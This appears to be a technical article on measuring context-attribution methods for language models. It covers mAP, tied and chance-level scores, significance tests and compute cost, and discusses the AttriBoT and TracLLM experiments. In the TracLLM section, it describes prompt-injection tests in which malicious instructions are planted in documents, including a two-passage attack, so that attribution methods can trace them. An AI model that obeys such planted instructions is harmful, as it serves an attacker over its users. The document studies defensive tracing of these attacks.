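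If a tester does cut the scores, it is worth checking whether the exact threshold matters. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) averages results over 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95 of the normalised scale, so that they don't depend on one arbitrary threshold. It applies the thresholds to the method's scores, but they can be applied to the reference scores in the same way. After rescaling the *Petrel* scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, 15 of the 19 thresholds select only sentences 3 and 9. The three highest select only sentence 3, and the lowest selects sentences 4, 7 and 12 as well as 3 and 9.

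## How does mean average precision score a ranking, within and across datasets?

With the important sources labelled, the tester sorts all the sources by the attribution method's scores and checks how close to the top the important ones come. Precision at rank k is the share of the first k sources that are important. Average precision (AP) takes the precision at each rank that holds an important source, then averages those values. If there are R important sources, and k₁ is the rank of the first one in the list, k₂ the rank of the next and so on, then

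AP = (1/R) · (1/k₁ + 2/k₂ + … + R/k_R)

In the *Petrel* example, sentences 3 and 9 are important, so R = 2. A method that ranks them 1st and 4th has a precision of 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/4 at rank 4, so its AP is 0.75. A method that ranks them 2nd and 3rd has precisions of 1/2 and 2/3, so its AP is 0.58. The first method gets the higher AP, even though a person reading down its list would need four sentences to find both important ones instead of three.

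Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values over the examples in a dataset. Every example counts equally, whether its context has ten sources or a hundred.

Some software stops at a cutoff rank k, so its denominator needs checking. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, divide by the smaller of R and k. They point out that dividing by k keeps even a perfect ranking from reaching 1 when R is below k. Dividing by a cutoff of 10 would give a perfect ranking of the *Petrel* sentences a score of only 0.2. Liu and colleagues mention no cutoff, and with contexts of about 40 sources there is little reason to use one.

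### What average precision ignores

AP depends only on the ranks of the important sources. A method that scores sentence 3 at 0.02, sentence 9 at 0.01 and the other ten sentences at zero gets a perfect AP of 1, even though the reference scores for sentences 3 and 9 are 6.0 and 5.0. AP stays at 1 if sentences 3 and 9 swap places or the other ten are reordered among themselves.

This suits a tester who only wants to recover the few outliers. But a method can have a high AP even if its scores are poor estimates of the leave-one-out scores. Someone who wants to know how much less probable the answer becomes without sentence 3 needs a measure that compares the scores themselves.

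AP also gives most of its weight to the first few ranks. If an example has a single important source, AP falls by 0.5 when that source drops from 1st to 2nd place, but by less than 0.01 when it drops from 11th to 12th.

### Tied and unscored sources

Sorting gives a definite ranking only if no two sources have the same score. Methods that save compute by skipping sources often leave many without a score. Liu and colleagues test two such methods. Hierarchical attribution removes whole paragraphs first, then scores individual sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effect. Proxy model pruning uses a small model's scores to choose which sources the large model will score. In an average HotpotQA context, keeping two of the ten or so paragraphs leaves about 33 of the 41 sentences without a score of their own. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they rank those sentences.

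Suppose a method keeps four of the twelve *Petrel* sentences, ranks sentence 3 first and discards sentence 9. The eight unscored sentences share ranks 5 to 12. AP is 0.70 if sentence 9 is placed at rank 5 and 0.58 if it is placed at rank 12. A method that gives all twelve sentences the same score could get an AP anywhere from 0.13 to 1.00.

A tester can get the 1.00 by accident, because many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. If the tester has already listed the sources by reference score, the tied sources keep that order and a useless method gets a perfect score.

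McSherry and Najork (2008), in *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, solve the problem by averaging AP over every possible ordering of the ties. Their formula does this without listing the orderings. Take a tied group of n sources, r of them important, with t sources ranked above the group and b important ones among those t. Position j in the group contributes

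(r/n) · [b + 1 + (j − t − 1)·(r − 1)/(n − 1)] / j

Here r/n is the probability that position j holds an important source. The bracket is the expected number of important sources from the top of the list through position j, given that j holds one. A source with no ties is a group of one, so the last term in the bracket is zero. The tester adds the contributions of all positions and divides by R.

In the example with eight unscored sentences, each position j from 5 to 12 contributes (1/8)·(2/j), and these contributions add up to 0.255. Sentence 3 contributes 1, so the tie-aware AP is 1.255/2, or 0.63.

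McSherry and Najork worked on web search, where a simple signal such as the number of links to a page produces many ties. They found that the order given to tied pages could change which signal looked better. In their timing test on 28,043 queries, handling ties properly added negligible time for most measures, including AP.

After pruning, the tester can often rank the discarded sources instead of treating them all as tied. Proxy model pruning already gives every source a small-model score, so the discarded sources can follow the retained ones in order of that score. Hierarchical attribution scores each discarded paragraph, which orders the paragraphs but leaves the sentences within each one tied, and the tie-aware formula can handle those ties. A paper should state which rule it used, because the choice affects the results of the methods it presents as saving compute.

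### The score of a random ranking

A random ranking scores well above zero, and its expected AP depends on the number of sources N and the number of important ones R. It is the same as the tie-aware score when all N sources form one tied group. Setting n = N, r = R and t = b = 0 in the formula above and adding up the N positions gives

expected AP = (1/N) · [(R − 1)/(N − 1) · (N − H_N) + H_N]

where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is the N-th harmonic number. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already obtained a closed expression for this quantity, and Manzhos and colleagues derive one for any cutoff.

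Papers often use R/N instead, the proportion of sources that are important. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that this is too low. With five documents, two of them relevant, R/N is 0.40, but the average over all ten possible rankings is 0.593. The reason is that AP measures precision only at ranks that hold a relevant document, so each of those precisions counts at least one hit. Bestgen found that the error falls below 0.01 once a collection has 600 documents. Search engines work at that scale or far above it, but contexts of a few dozen sources don't:

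| Sources (N) | Important sources (R) | R/N | Expected AP of a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 41 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Individual random rankings vary a lot around these averages. Manzhos and colleagues also derive the variance. Direct calculation for two important sources gives a standard deviation of 0.19 with 12 sources and 0.13 with 41. In the 41-source case, that is as large as the mean, so a single example is little evidence of a method's skill. Over 1,000 such examples, the standard error of a random method's mAP is only about 0.004. At that sample size, almost any method with some skill will beat chance significantly, so beating chance is a weak result.

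### Comparing datasets

Because the chance level depends on N and R, the same mAP can mean different things on different datasets. An mAP of 0.40 is barely above chance if every context has 12 sources, two of them important, but about three times chance if every context has 41 sources and two are still important.

Source size also affects the chance level. In HotpotQA, switching from sentences to paragraphs raises it from 0.13 to 0.37 if two sources are important in both cases. A method could therefore get a higher mAP on paragraphs than on sentences without being any better at finding the important sources.

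Context length probably matters less when comparing Liu and colleagues' three datasets. If each example had two important sources, the datasets' average numbers of sources would give chance levels between about 0.11 and 0.14. Differences in R, the number of important sources, could matter more, but the table of dataset statistics doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues do plot the three datasets separately, which is the simplest precaution, because an average can hide that a method does worse on most datasets. For example, a method with mAPs of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.65 has a higher average than one that gets 0.70 on all three, although it is worse on two of them.

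Reporting the chance level next to each mAP also helps. The tester should calculate it from each example's own N and R and then take the mean, because using the average N in the formula can give the wrong level. For example, if half the contexts have 10 sources and half have 72, with two important sources in each, the true chance level is about 0.23, but the formula gives 0.13 for the average N of 41.

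Another option is to subtract chance from the score. Feng and Karmaker (2023), in *Joint upper & expected value normalization for evaluation of retrieval systems*, test two ways of doing this. One of them, for a score that is at least as good as chance, is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (ideal − chance)

The normalized score is AP minus the chance level, divided by the ideal AP of 1 minus the chance level. A perfect ranking therefore still gets 1, and a ranking at chance level gets 0. For scores below chance, the divisor is the chance level instead, so the lowest possible score is −1. An AP of 0.60 becomes 0.41 with two important sources among 12, and 0.54 with two among 41.

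Feng and Karmaker applied this to eight ranking methods on two web-search datasets. They measured the swap rate, which is how often two samples disagree about which of two methods is better. They report that chance correction lowered the swap rate of mAP by 28% across datasets and by 26% across sets of queries from the same dataset. The correction made less difference to conclusions drawn from a whole dataset. They ran 140 significance tests on pairs of methods using nDCG, the graded measure from the previous section. With all queries included, the formula above changed no outcomes on one dataset and six on the other. It mattered mainly for queries on which methods did little better than chance, where it changed 46 and 24 outcomes respectively.

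Chance correction is most useful when N and R vary a lot, or when methods are close to chance. It doesn't make datasets fully comparable, because the important sources may be harder to identify in one dataset than in another, and no formula based on N and R can adjust for that.

### Other ranking measures

Several other measures can compare a method's scores with the reference, and they don't always rank the same method first. Two invented methods for the *Petrel* context illustrate this. Method A finds the strongest source but is poor at everything else. It ranks the sentences in the order 3, 2, 8, 9, 11, 5, 1, 6, 10, 4, 12, 7, with scores of 5.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1 and −0.2. Method B reproduces every reference score exactly except that of sentence 7, which it scores 6.5 instead of 0.3. The important sentences, 3 and 9, are therefore 1st and 4th in method A's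 ranking, and 2nd and 3rd in method B's.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| nDCG | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rank-biased overlap, persistence 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Rank-biased overlap, persistence 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Recall at 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.18 | 0.98 |

Recall at k is the share of the important sources that appear in the first k places. It depends heavily on k. Method A is ahead at k = 1, method B is ahead at k = 3, and they tie at k = 2 and k = 4. Recall is the right measure for a pruning step. If the large model will rescore the surviving sources, the important ones only need to survive, in any order. Liu and colleagues use recall for this purpose.

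The Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores are to a straight-line relation. It is the only measure in the table that uses the size of the method's scores, but it ignores their overall scale, so a method that halves every reference score still gets a perfect 1. A few large values can also dominate it. Liu and colleagues use it to check their approximations, and they appear to pool sources from all the examples into a single correlation. Examples with large scores then count the most, and those may be the ones with long responses. A pooled correlation can also be high because a method identifies which examples have large scores, even if it ranks sources poorly within each example. Averaging the correlations from each example avoids this.

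Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Method B scores far higher on it because it ranks the ten unimportant sentences almost correctly, whereas method A scrambles their order. Like Kendall's τ_b, Spearman's correlation here mostly measures the order of scores that hardly differ from zero.

Method A also scores higher on nDCG, as it does on AP, because ranking the strongest source first outweighs ranking the other one fourth. The values in the table use the reference scores directly as gains. Search researchers often calculate the gain as 2 to the power of the label, minus 1, which suits labels from 0 to 4. That formula would turn leave-one-out scores of 6.0 and 5.0 into gains of 63 and 31, making sentence 3 look about twice as important as sentence 9. A tester who reports nDCG should therefore specify the gains.

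Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two rankings without labelling any source as important. At each depth d, it takes the share of sources that the two top-d lists have in common, then forms a weighted average:

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · (number of shared sources in the top d) / d

The persistence p, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.5, the first depth has half the total weight and method A wins, because its top sentence is correct. With p = 0.9, the first depth has only a tenth of the weight and method B wins. (The table breaks ties by sentence number and counts the rankings as fully agreeing beyond depth 12.)

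Trinh and colleagues use RBO with p = 0.5 to check whether an attribution method ranks the same segments in the same order before and after fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, the four methods they test score between 0.36 and 0.43. If those contexts had six segments, as in their cybersecurity benchmark, two random orderings would average about 0.33 by chance, so the agreement would be only slightly better than random.

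mAP is a sensible main measure of whether a method recovers the outliers in a leave-one-out reference. Recall at the planned cutoff is worth adding if the method will be used for pruning, and a correlation within each example is worth adding if anyone will use the score values and not just the ranking. A method with the highest mAP may be the wrong choice if another method does better on the measure closest to the intended use.

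### Whether average precision can be averaged

Information-retrieval researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to average AP values. A mean is easiest to interpret on an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. AP may not be such a scale. With one important source, AP is the reciprocal rank, or 1 divided by that source's rank. Suppose one method ranks the important source 1st, 2nd and 4th on three examples, and another ranks it 2nd every time. The first method has the better mean reciprocal rank, 0.58 against 0.50, but the worse average rank, 2.33 against 2.00. They disagree because AP counts the step from 1st to 2nd place twice as much as the step from 2nd to 4th, a weighting that needs to be justified.

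Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, lists averaging reciprocal ranks as a mistake and also objects that mAP rests on unrealistic assumptions. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) points out that the number of relevant items determines which values a measure can take, so the scale changes from one query to the next. This affects mAP directly, because AP cannot fall between 0.5 and 1 when there is one important source, but can be 0.58, 0.75 or 0.83 when there are two. Although both scales run up to 1, the paper compares averaging across them to "mixing apples with oranges".

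Others replied to Fuhr that researchers should not treat all his rules as absolute. Alistair Moffat later disputed the argument about scales. He wrote that its supporters want researchers to discard measures such as AP or adapt them so that their values are evenly spaced. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) calls this summary "at best, reductive", because the aim was to lay theoretical and experimental foundations for evaluation, not to decide which measures people may use.

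For attribution, the objection is most convincing against treating a difference in mAP as an amount of faithfulness, because a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 may not be the same improvement as one from 0.80 to 0.90. It matters less to someone who only wants to choose between two methods and accepts that the top ranks should count most.

A simple check is to count the examples on which each method has the higher AP. This still uses AP to decide which ranking is better, but it ignores the size of the difference on each example. In the example with three questions, each method wins once and they tie once, so the 0.08 difference in the mean comes entirely from how AP spaces its values. If a method has the higher mAP and wins clearly more examples than it loses, the dispute over scales probably doesn't affect the choice of method. If the two results conflict, a paper should report both.

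### How certain is a difference between two methods?

AP varies widely between examples, so a small difference in mAP may be due to which examples the tester happened to draw. Both methods normally run on the same examples, which means that the tester can work with the difference in AP on each one. Two standard procedures use these differences:

- The paired bootstrap draws a new sample of examples, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and calculates the mean difference. After some 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.
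- The paired permutation test flips the sign of each difference at random, which would make no difference on average if the two methods were interchangeable. It then counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Suppose two methods have mAPs of 0.72 and 0.70 on the same 1,000 examples, and the standard deviation of AP is 0.30 for each method. The per-example differences in AP have a smaller standard deviation, 0.25, because an example that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.02 runs from roughly 0.005 to 0.035. A tester who ignored the pairing would get an interval from about −0.006 to 0.046 and couldn't rule out that the methods are equally good. With only 100 examples, even the paired interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.07.

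These calculations assume independent examples, but SQuAD has many questions about each Wikipedia article, and questions about the same article share a context. A method that does badly on one of these questions may well do badly on the others. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole articles with all their questions, or the interval will probably be too narrow.

A large sample doesn't help much if most of its examples can't separate the methods. Feng and Karmaker took one dataset and selected the 1,000 queries on which the ranking methods came closest to chance. Using ordinary nDCG, they found a significant difference in only 33 of 140 comparisons. In attribution, contexts with many weakly important sources could be similarly uninformative. Plotting a histogram of the differences in AP, rather than reporting only a single mean, would reveal this.

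Testing many methods at once also makes false positives more likely, and Fuhr lists ignoring this among common mistakes. Twenty settings of an approximation, such as different small models and different amounts of pruning, make 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The tester can limit this by choosing a few comparisons in advance or by using a stricter threshold, such as 5% divided by the number of comparisons.

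The best of twenty settings will also look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck. Choosing the setting on some examples and reporting its mAP on others removes this bias. Fuhr warns that a single split gives unreliable results, so it is safer to repeat the procedure with different splits.

Carterette and Allan argue that studies of evaluation methods should meet the standard expected of retrieval experiments, with several datasets, several subsets of the data, and hypothesis tests against baselines. Feng and Karmaker found that chance correction makes mAP more consistent on two web-search datasets, but this would need to be tested on contexts of 40 sentences before assuming it holds there.

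A significant difference can also be too small to matter, since even an improvement of 0.002 can be significant with enough examples. Fuhr criticises papers that leave out effect sizes and considers relative improvements in means inappropriate. A percentage can also be ambiguous. If exact leave-one-out scored 0.80 against human labels, the 10% loss that Liu and colleagues report could mean 0.72 (a tenth less) or 0.70 (ten points less). Giving both mAPs, their difference and its interval avoids the ambiguity, and adding the chance level lets readers judge how much of the possible improvement a method has achieved.

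## How are accuracy and compute cost compared, and what did the main experiment find?

Exact leave-one-out always has a perfect mAP against a leave-one-out reference, because the two sets of scores are the same. Ranking methods by mAP alone would therefore put exact leave-one-out at the top, even though testers hope to avoid running it. A useful comparison also has to include how much compute each method uses, which can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

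Results from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, show how much an accuracy figure can hide. They took 100 long documents from MuSiQue, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in each. Each attribution method then had to name the five passages of 100 words that contributed most to the answer the attacker wanted. Since the experimenters knew where the instructions were, they could calculate precision and recall, counting a passage as correct if it contained part of an instruction. The model was Llama 3.1 8B:

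| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 |
| Shapley values, 5 orderings | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 |
| Shapley values, 20 orderings | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |

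"Each passage alone" means the model sees one passage as its entire context, and the tester records the answer's probability. The two Shapley rows average over different numbers of random orders for adding the passages. TracLLM scores groups of passages and repeatedly splits the highest-scoring groups. Leave-one-out does badly here because the other four copies of the instruction make up for the deleted one.

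TracLLM and the single-passage method have the same precision and recall, but TracLLM takes 96 times as long. Wang and colleagues set ContextCite and the five-ordering Shapley method to use roughly as much compute as TracLLM, for example by giving ContextCite 500 altered contexts instead of its usual 64. This makes the comparison among those three fairer, but it can't show that a method using far less compute does equally well.

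### Reading a Pareto front

A plot of accuracy against compute makes such cases obvious. One method dominates another if it is at least as accurate and uses no more compute, and is strictly better on one of the two. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto front. In the table, these are the model's own citations, the single-passage method and Shapley values with 20 orderings. The other five use more compute than the single-passage method and are no more accurate. Someone with a fixed compute budget can pick the most accurate method on the front that fits within it.

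Being on the front is weak evidence by itself that a method is good. The method that uses the least compute is always on the front, even though here it finds only 17% of the relevant passages. Shapley values with 20 orderings are on the front because of a lead of 0.01, which could easily be due to chance with 100 documents, and they use 447 times as much compute as the single-passage method.

The front also depends on the test cases. When Wang and colleagues inserted the instruction only once, TracLLM's recall was 0.93 and the single-passage method's was 0.84, averaged over three datasets. In another test, with GPT-4o-mini, the attack needed two passages, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other instructing the model to output it. TracLLM's recall was 0.95, but the single-passage method's was 0.14 because neither passage has much effect alone. A tester who expects attacks like this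 has a good reason to use TracLLM, even though it is slower.

Many methods have a setting that trades accuracy for cost, so each one traces a curve on the plot, and the curves of two methods can cross. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, present a method that chooses which sources to include in each run based on the results so far. It keeps an uncertain estimate of every source's weight, draws a plausible set of weights, runs the model on the sources with positive draws, and updates the estimate. They compared it with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random subsets, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The table gives the top-k drop per token, where higher is better:

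| Model calls | Bandit method, k = 1 | SHAP, k = 1 | Bandit method, k = 5 | SHAP, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

With 20 calls, the bandit method is far ahead. With 100 calls, the bandit method and SHAP are almost level at k = 1, and SHAP leads at k = 5. A paper that tested only one budget could therefore have reported either a large advantage for the bandit method or none. Pan and colleagues expect SHAP and ContextCite to catch up, and perhaps do better, when the budget is large.

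Exact leave-one-out is missing from this comparison, although it takes only about 42 calls for an average HotpotQA context. It would normally fit within a budget of 60 calls, and at k = 1 no method could score higher.

### What counts as cost

Liu and colleagues report compute cost in both floating-point operations (FLOPs) and GPU-seconds. They use a formula to estimate FLOPs, the additions and multiplications that a computation requires, and they measure GPU-seconds directly. One GPU (the type of processor that runs these models) working for four seconds uses four GPU-seconds, as do four GPUs working for one second.

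FLOPs don't depend on the hardware or on how efficient the code is, so they are easier to compare across papers. But they leave out the time a GPU spends moving data or waiting. Liu and colleagues ran models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on one GPU and split larger ones across several. GPU-seconds include the time each GPU spends waiting for its part of the work, so a large model can take more GPU-seconds relative to a small one than their parameter counts suggest.

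The compute used by exact leave-one-out, relative to generating the response, differs greatly between GPU-seconds and FLOPs. Liu and colleagues report that their approximations are more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and make attribution 30 times faster than generating the response. If both figures refer to the same setting, exact leave-one-out takes roughly ten times as many GPU-seconds as generation. For an average HotpotQA question, it takes nearly 40 times as many FLOPs, because generation processes the context only once. Generation is slow relative to its FLOPs because the model writes one token at a time, which leaves much of the GPU's capacity idle.

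Papers that use commercial models often count model calls instead of seconds, which makes sense when the user can't see the hardware. Pan and colleagues ran their own method and SHAP through a commercial service, but they ran ContextCite on a local GPU because its implementation needs probabilities that the service doesn't return. Because the hardware differed, comparing the three methods' running times would have meant little.

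But one call can use much more compute than another. Exact leave-one-out takes slightly fewer calls on QASPER than on HotpotQA but about three times as many FLOPs, because QASPER's sources are whole paragraphs. Even when both methods made the same number of calls, Pan and colleagues found that their method took 33.9 seconds per example and SHAP took 36.9, mainly because their method's average call was 8% shorter.

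Counting calls can also understate how much compute a method saves. Suppose TracLLM has to find the five most important of 200 passages. It scores eight groups of 25, keeps the best five, splits each in half, and repeats until every group is a single passage. Scoring the groups with Shapley values takes at most 58 calls per random ordering, against 200 for Shapley values on the individual passages. That is 3.4 times fewer calls, but TracLLM processes about nine times less text, because it drops the other groups from the context and so its later calls are short.

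The reported compute cost of an attribution method depends on which model calls are counted. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improves on search methods that rank the regions of an image by masking them. Its method first looks for a promising set of regions, then starts the search from there. The reported cost, in thousands of forward passes, includes this first step but not the passes used to evaluate the finished ranking. On one set of images, using a starting set raised the total from 1,520 passes to 1,870, an increase that would have been easy to miss if only the main search had been counted. The paper leaves the figure blank for gradient methods, whose passes aren't comparable because they also run backwards through the network.

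Gu and colleagues also report the time and memory needed to find a mask that corrects a model's false answer about a picture. With a model of about three billion parameters, their method took 15.8 seconds and used 7.2 GB of memory per example. A gradient-based method took 11.3 seconds but used 27.1 GB, or 16.0 GB after the experimenters reworked it to save memory. Only the slower method would run on an 8 GB graphics card.

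### Counting the FLOPs

Liu and colleagues use the common estimate that a forward pass takes two FLOPs per parameter for each token. Let P be the number of parameters in the target model, T the number of tokens in each source and |C| the number of sources. Running the target model over one source then takes 2PT FLOPs. Exact leave-one-out makes |C| passes, each over the |C| − 1 sources that remain, so it takes

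2PT · |C| · (|C| − 1)

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 41 sources of 30 tokens each, which is close to an average HotpotQA question, 2PT is 4.2 trillion FLOPs. Multiplying by 41 × 40 = 1,640 gives about 6.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

This count excludes the question and the response, which are usually much shorter than the context. It also excludes the full-context pass, which the target model already completed when it generated the response.

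**Key-value caching.** At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from it. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it. If the tester deletes source 20, the keys and values of sources 1 to 19 stay the same, so the model can reuse stored copies and process only sources 21 to 41. Deleting the last source leaves no other source to process, while deleting the first leaves all 40. Adding up the passes gives

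2PT · [(|C| − 1) + (|C| − 2) + … + 0] = PT · |C| · (|C| − 1)

which is half the FLOPs of exact leave-one-out. The scores are the same apart from small rounding errors, so Liu and colleagues recommend always using caching.

The measured speedup was about 1.6, compared with a theoretical 2. A small part of the gap is because the question comes after the context in the prompts, so the model has to process the question and response again in every pass. If the two came to 60 tokens, the theoretical speedup would fall only to 1.9. The rest of the gap is probably because GPUs handle short passes less efficiently than long ones, and because reading the stored vectors takes time that FLOPs don't measure.

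The difference is large enough to change how methods rank. A method that skipped 45% of the passes would reduce both FLOPs and GPU-seconds by a factor of about 1.8, so it would rank below caching on FLOPs but above it on GPU-seconds. Caching would rank last on model calls because it doesn't save any.

**Proxy modelling** uses a smaller model, with P′ parameters, to compute all the scores for the target model's response. This takes 2P′T · |C| · (|C| − 1) FLOPs, a speedup of P/P′. For a 70-billion-parameter target, an 8-billion-parameter proxy uses 8.75 times fewer FLOPs, and a 1-billion-parameter proxy uses 70 times fewer. Proxy modelling doesn't reduce the number of calls either. Its reliability depends on how closely the two models' scores agree.

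**Hierarchical attribution.** The first stage scores whole groups of sources, such as paragraphs. The second scores the single sources of the best groups, in a shortened context that contains only those groups. With H sources in each group and a fraction β of the groups kept, the two stages take

2PT · (|C| / H) · (|C| − H) + 2PT · β|C| · (β|C| − 1)

FLOPs, and the speedup over exact leave-one-out is

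H(|C| − 1) / [(β²H + 1)|C| − βH − H]

With 41 sources in groups of four and a fifth of the groups kept, the first stage takes about 379 times 2PT of compute and the second takes 59 times 2PT. The total is 438 times 2PT instead of 1,640, a speedup of 3.7. Because the first stage takes most of the compute, keeping fewer groups barely helps, and the speedup cannot exceed 4.3 with groups of this size. Keeping more groups lowers the speedup. Liu and colleagues advise keeping three to five paragraphs or sentences, and keeping four of ten paragraphs reduces the speedup to 2.6.

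**Proxy model pruning.** A proxy scores all the sources, and the target model then rescores the best fraction α in a context that contains only those sources. The cost is

2P′T · |C| · (|C| − 1) + 2PT · α|C| · (α|C| − 1)

and the speedup is

P(|C| − 1) / [(α²P + P′)|C| − αP − P′]

If the number of sources kept stays fixed while the context grows, the speedup approaches P/P′, the same as with the proxy alone. (The last line of the published derivation mistakenly gives the limit as P.) With a context of 41 sources, a 1-billion-parameter proxy and ten sources kept, the speedup is 14, far below the limit of 70, because the target model's second stage takes most of the compute. With 400 sources it would be 67.

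The methods combine. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues list caching with each of the other three methods, and caching with a proxy and hierarchical attribution together. For the same 41 sources, the formulas give:

| Method | FLOPs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 6.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Key-value caching | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| Hierarchical, groups of four, a fifth kept | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 |
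| Pruning with an 8B proxy, ten sources kept | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5.9 |
| 8B proxy | 7.9 × 10¹⁴ | 8.75 |
| Pruning with a 1B proxy, ten sources kept | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 14 |
| 1B proxy | 9.8 × 10¹³ | 70 |
| Caching, 1B proxy and hierarchical together | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 520 |

The last figure is too high because the derivation leaves out two passes. The proxy didn't generate the response, so it needs its own pass over the full context, and the second stage needs a pass over the shortened one. These passes make little difference for the slower methods, but here they are a noticeable share of the small total. Including them lowers the speedup to about 430, or about 140 with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. So for a context like this one, a speedup above 300 requires the smallest Llama proxy, at least when measured in FLOPs.

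### Where grouping and pruning can go wrong

Hierarchical attribution assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 70B and found a Pearson correlation of 0.97 between the two, though a few paragraphs with very large scores could produce much of that correlation.

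The sum doesn't have to be exact, because the first stage only has to rank the right paragraphs near the top. In the *Petrel* example, sentences 3 and 9 have scores of 6.0 and 5.0, but removing both has an effect of only 6.5. If they were in the same paragraph, that paragraph would still rank first by a wide margin. Opposite effects are a bigger problem. If one sentence scores 5.0 and another in the same paragraph scores −4.8, the paragraph may score close to zero. The method would then discard the whole paragraph, including a source that is important according to the reference.

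When pruning, the proxy may discard an important source before the target model can score it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the proxy, choosing ten sources per question kept 85% of those with outlying scores. Keeping half of the sources raised this recall to about 90%. Recall can only fall when the proxy keeps fewer sources, so the advice to keep three to five sentences looks optimistic for anyone who needs to find every important one. The example pruning command that Liu and colleagues provide with their code keeps three.

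Both methods also score the surviving sources with the target model in a shortened context, where deleting a source may have a different effect than in the full context. If a discarded paragraph repeated a fact from a surviving sentence, that sentence will look more important than it does in the reference.

### The AttriBoT experiment

Liu and colleagues used two target models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, both trained to follow instructions. The Llama proxies had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen proxies had between 0.5 and 32 billion. The main results are for Llama.

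All three datasets consist of questions with a text that should contain the answer:

| | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998 |
| Source | Sentence | Sentence | Paragraph |
| Group for hierarchical attribution | Paragraph | Paragraph | Section |
| Sources per example | 50.1 | 41.2 | 38.2 |
| Groups per example | 10.0 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Tokens per example | 1,592 | 1,249 | 4,116 |
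| GPU-seconds to generate a response | 19.6 | 18 | 51.7 |

The HotpotQA examples are the first 1,000 in the dataset, and the others were sampled randomly from what was left after filtering. Liu and colleagues cut the SQuAD articles to ten paragraphs and removed questions with no answer in the text or whose answer comes later in the article. Their length limit for QASPER papers also excluded badly converted papers in which every line of mathematics had become a paragraph. Two of the 1,000 sampled examples were empty.

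The exact reference scores took a lot of compute. At ten times the compute used for generation, the HotpotQA questions alone would have needed about 50 GPU-hours.

The experiment included four baselines:

- Attention weights, added up over all of a source's tokens and over every layer and attention head. Adding them up probably favours long sources.
- The size of the gradient of the response's likelihood with respect to the source's tokens.
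- The similarity between the response and each source according to a small sentence-embedding model.
- ContextCite.

For each method, Liu and colleagues plotted mAP against the average GPU-seconds per example. On all three datasets, their methods formed the Pareto front across several orders of magnitude of compute. ContextCite could match the mAP of some of them only with orders of magnitude more compute. Even proxies alone were more faithful than many baselines that used far more compute. The fastest settings took less time than the embedding model and recovered the important sources better.

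Liu and colleagues give the mAP values only as points on these plots, not in a table, so anyone comparing a new method with theirs has to read the values off a graph or run the released code. They also don't state in the text what the mAP is at the 300-fold speedup when the target's own scores are the reference. The only loss they report there for that speedup is the 10% against human labels. The headline speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the plots, since a method can achieve almost any speedup if it loses enough accuracy.

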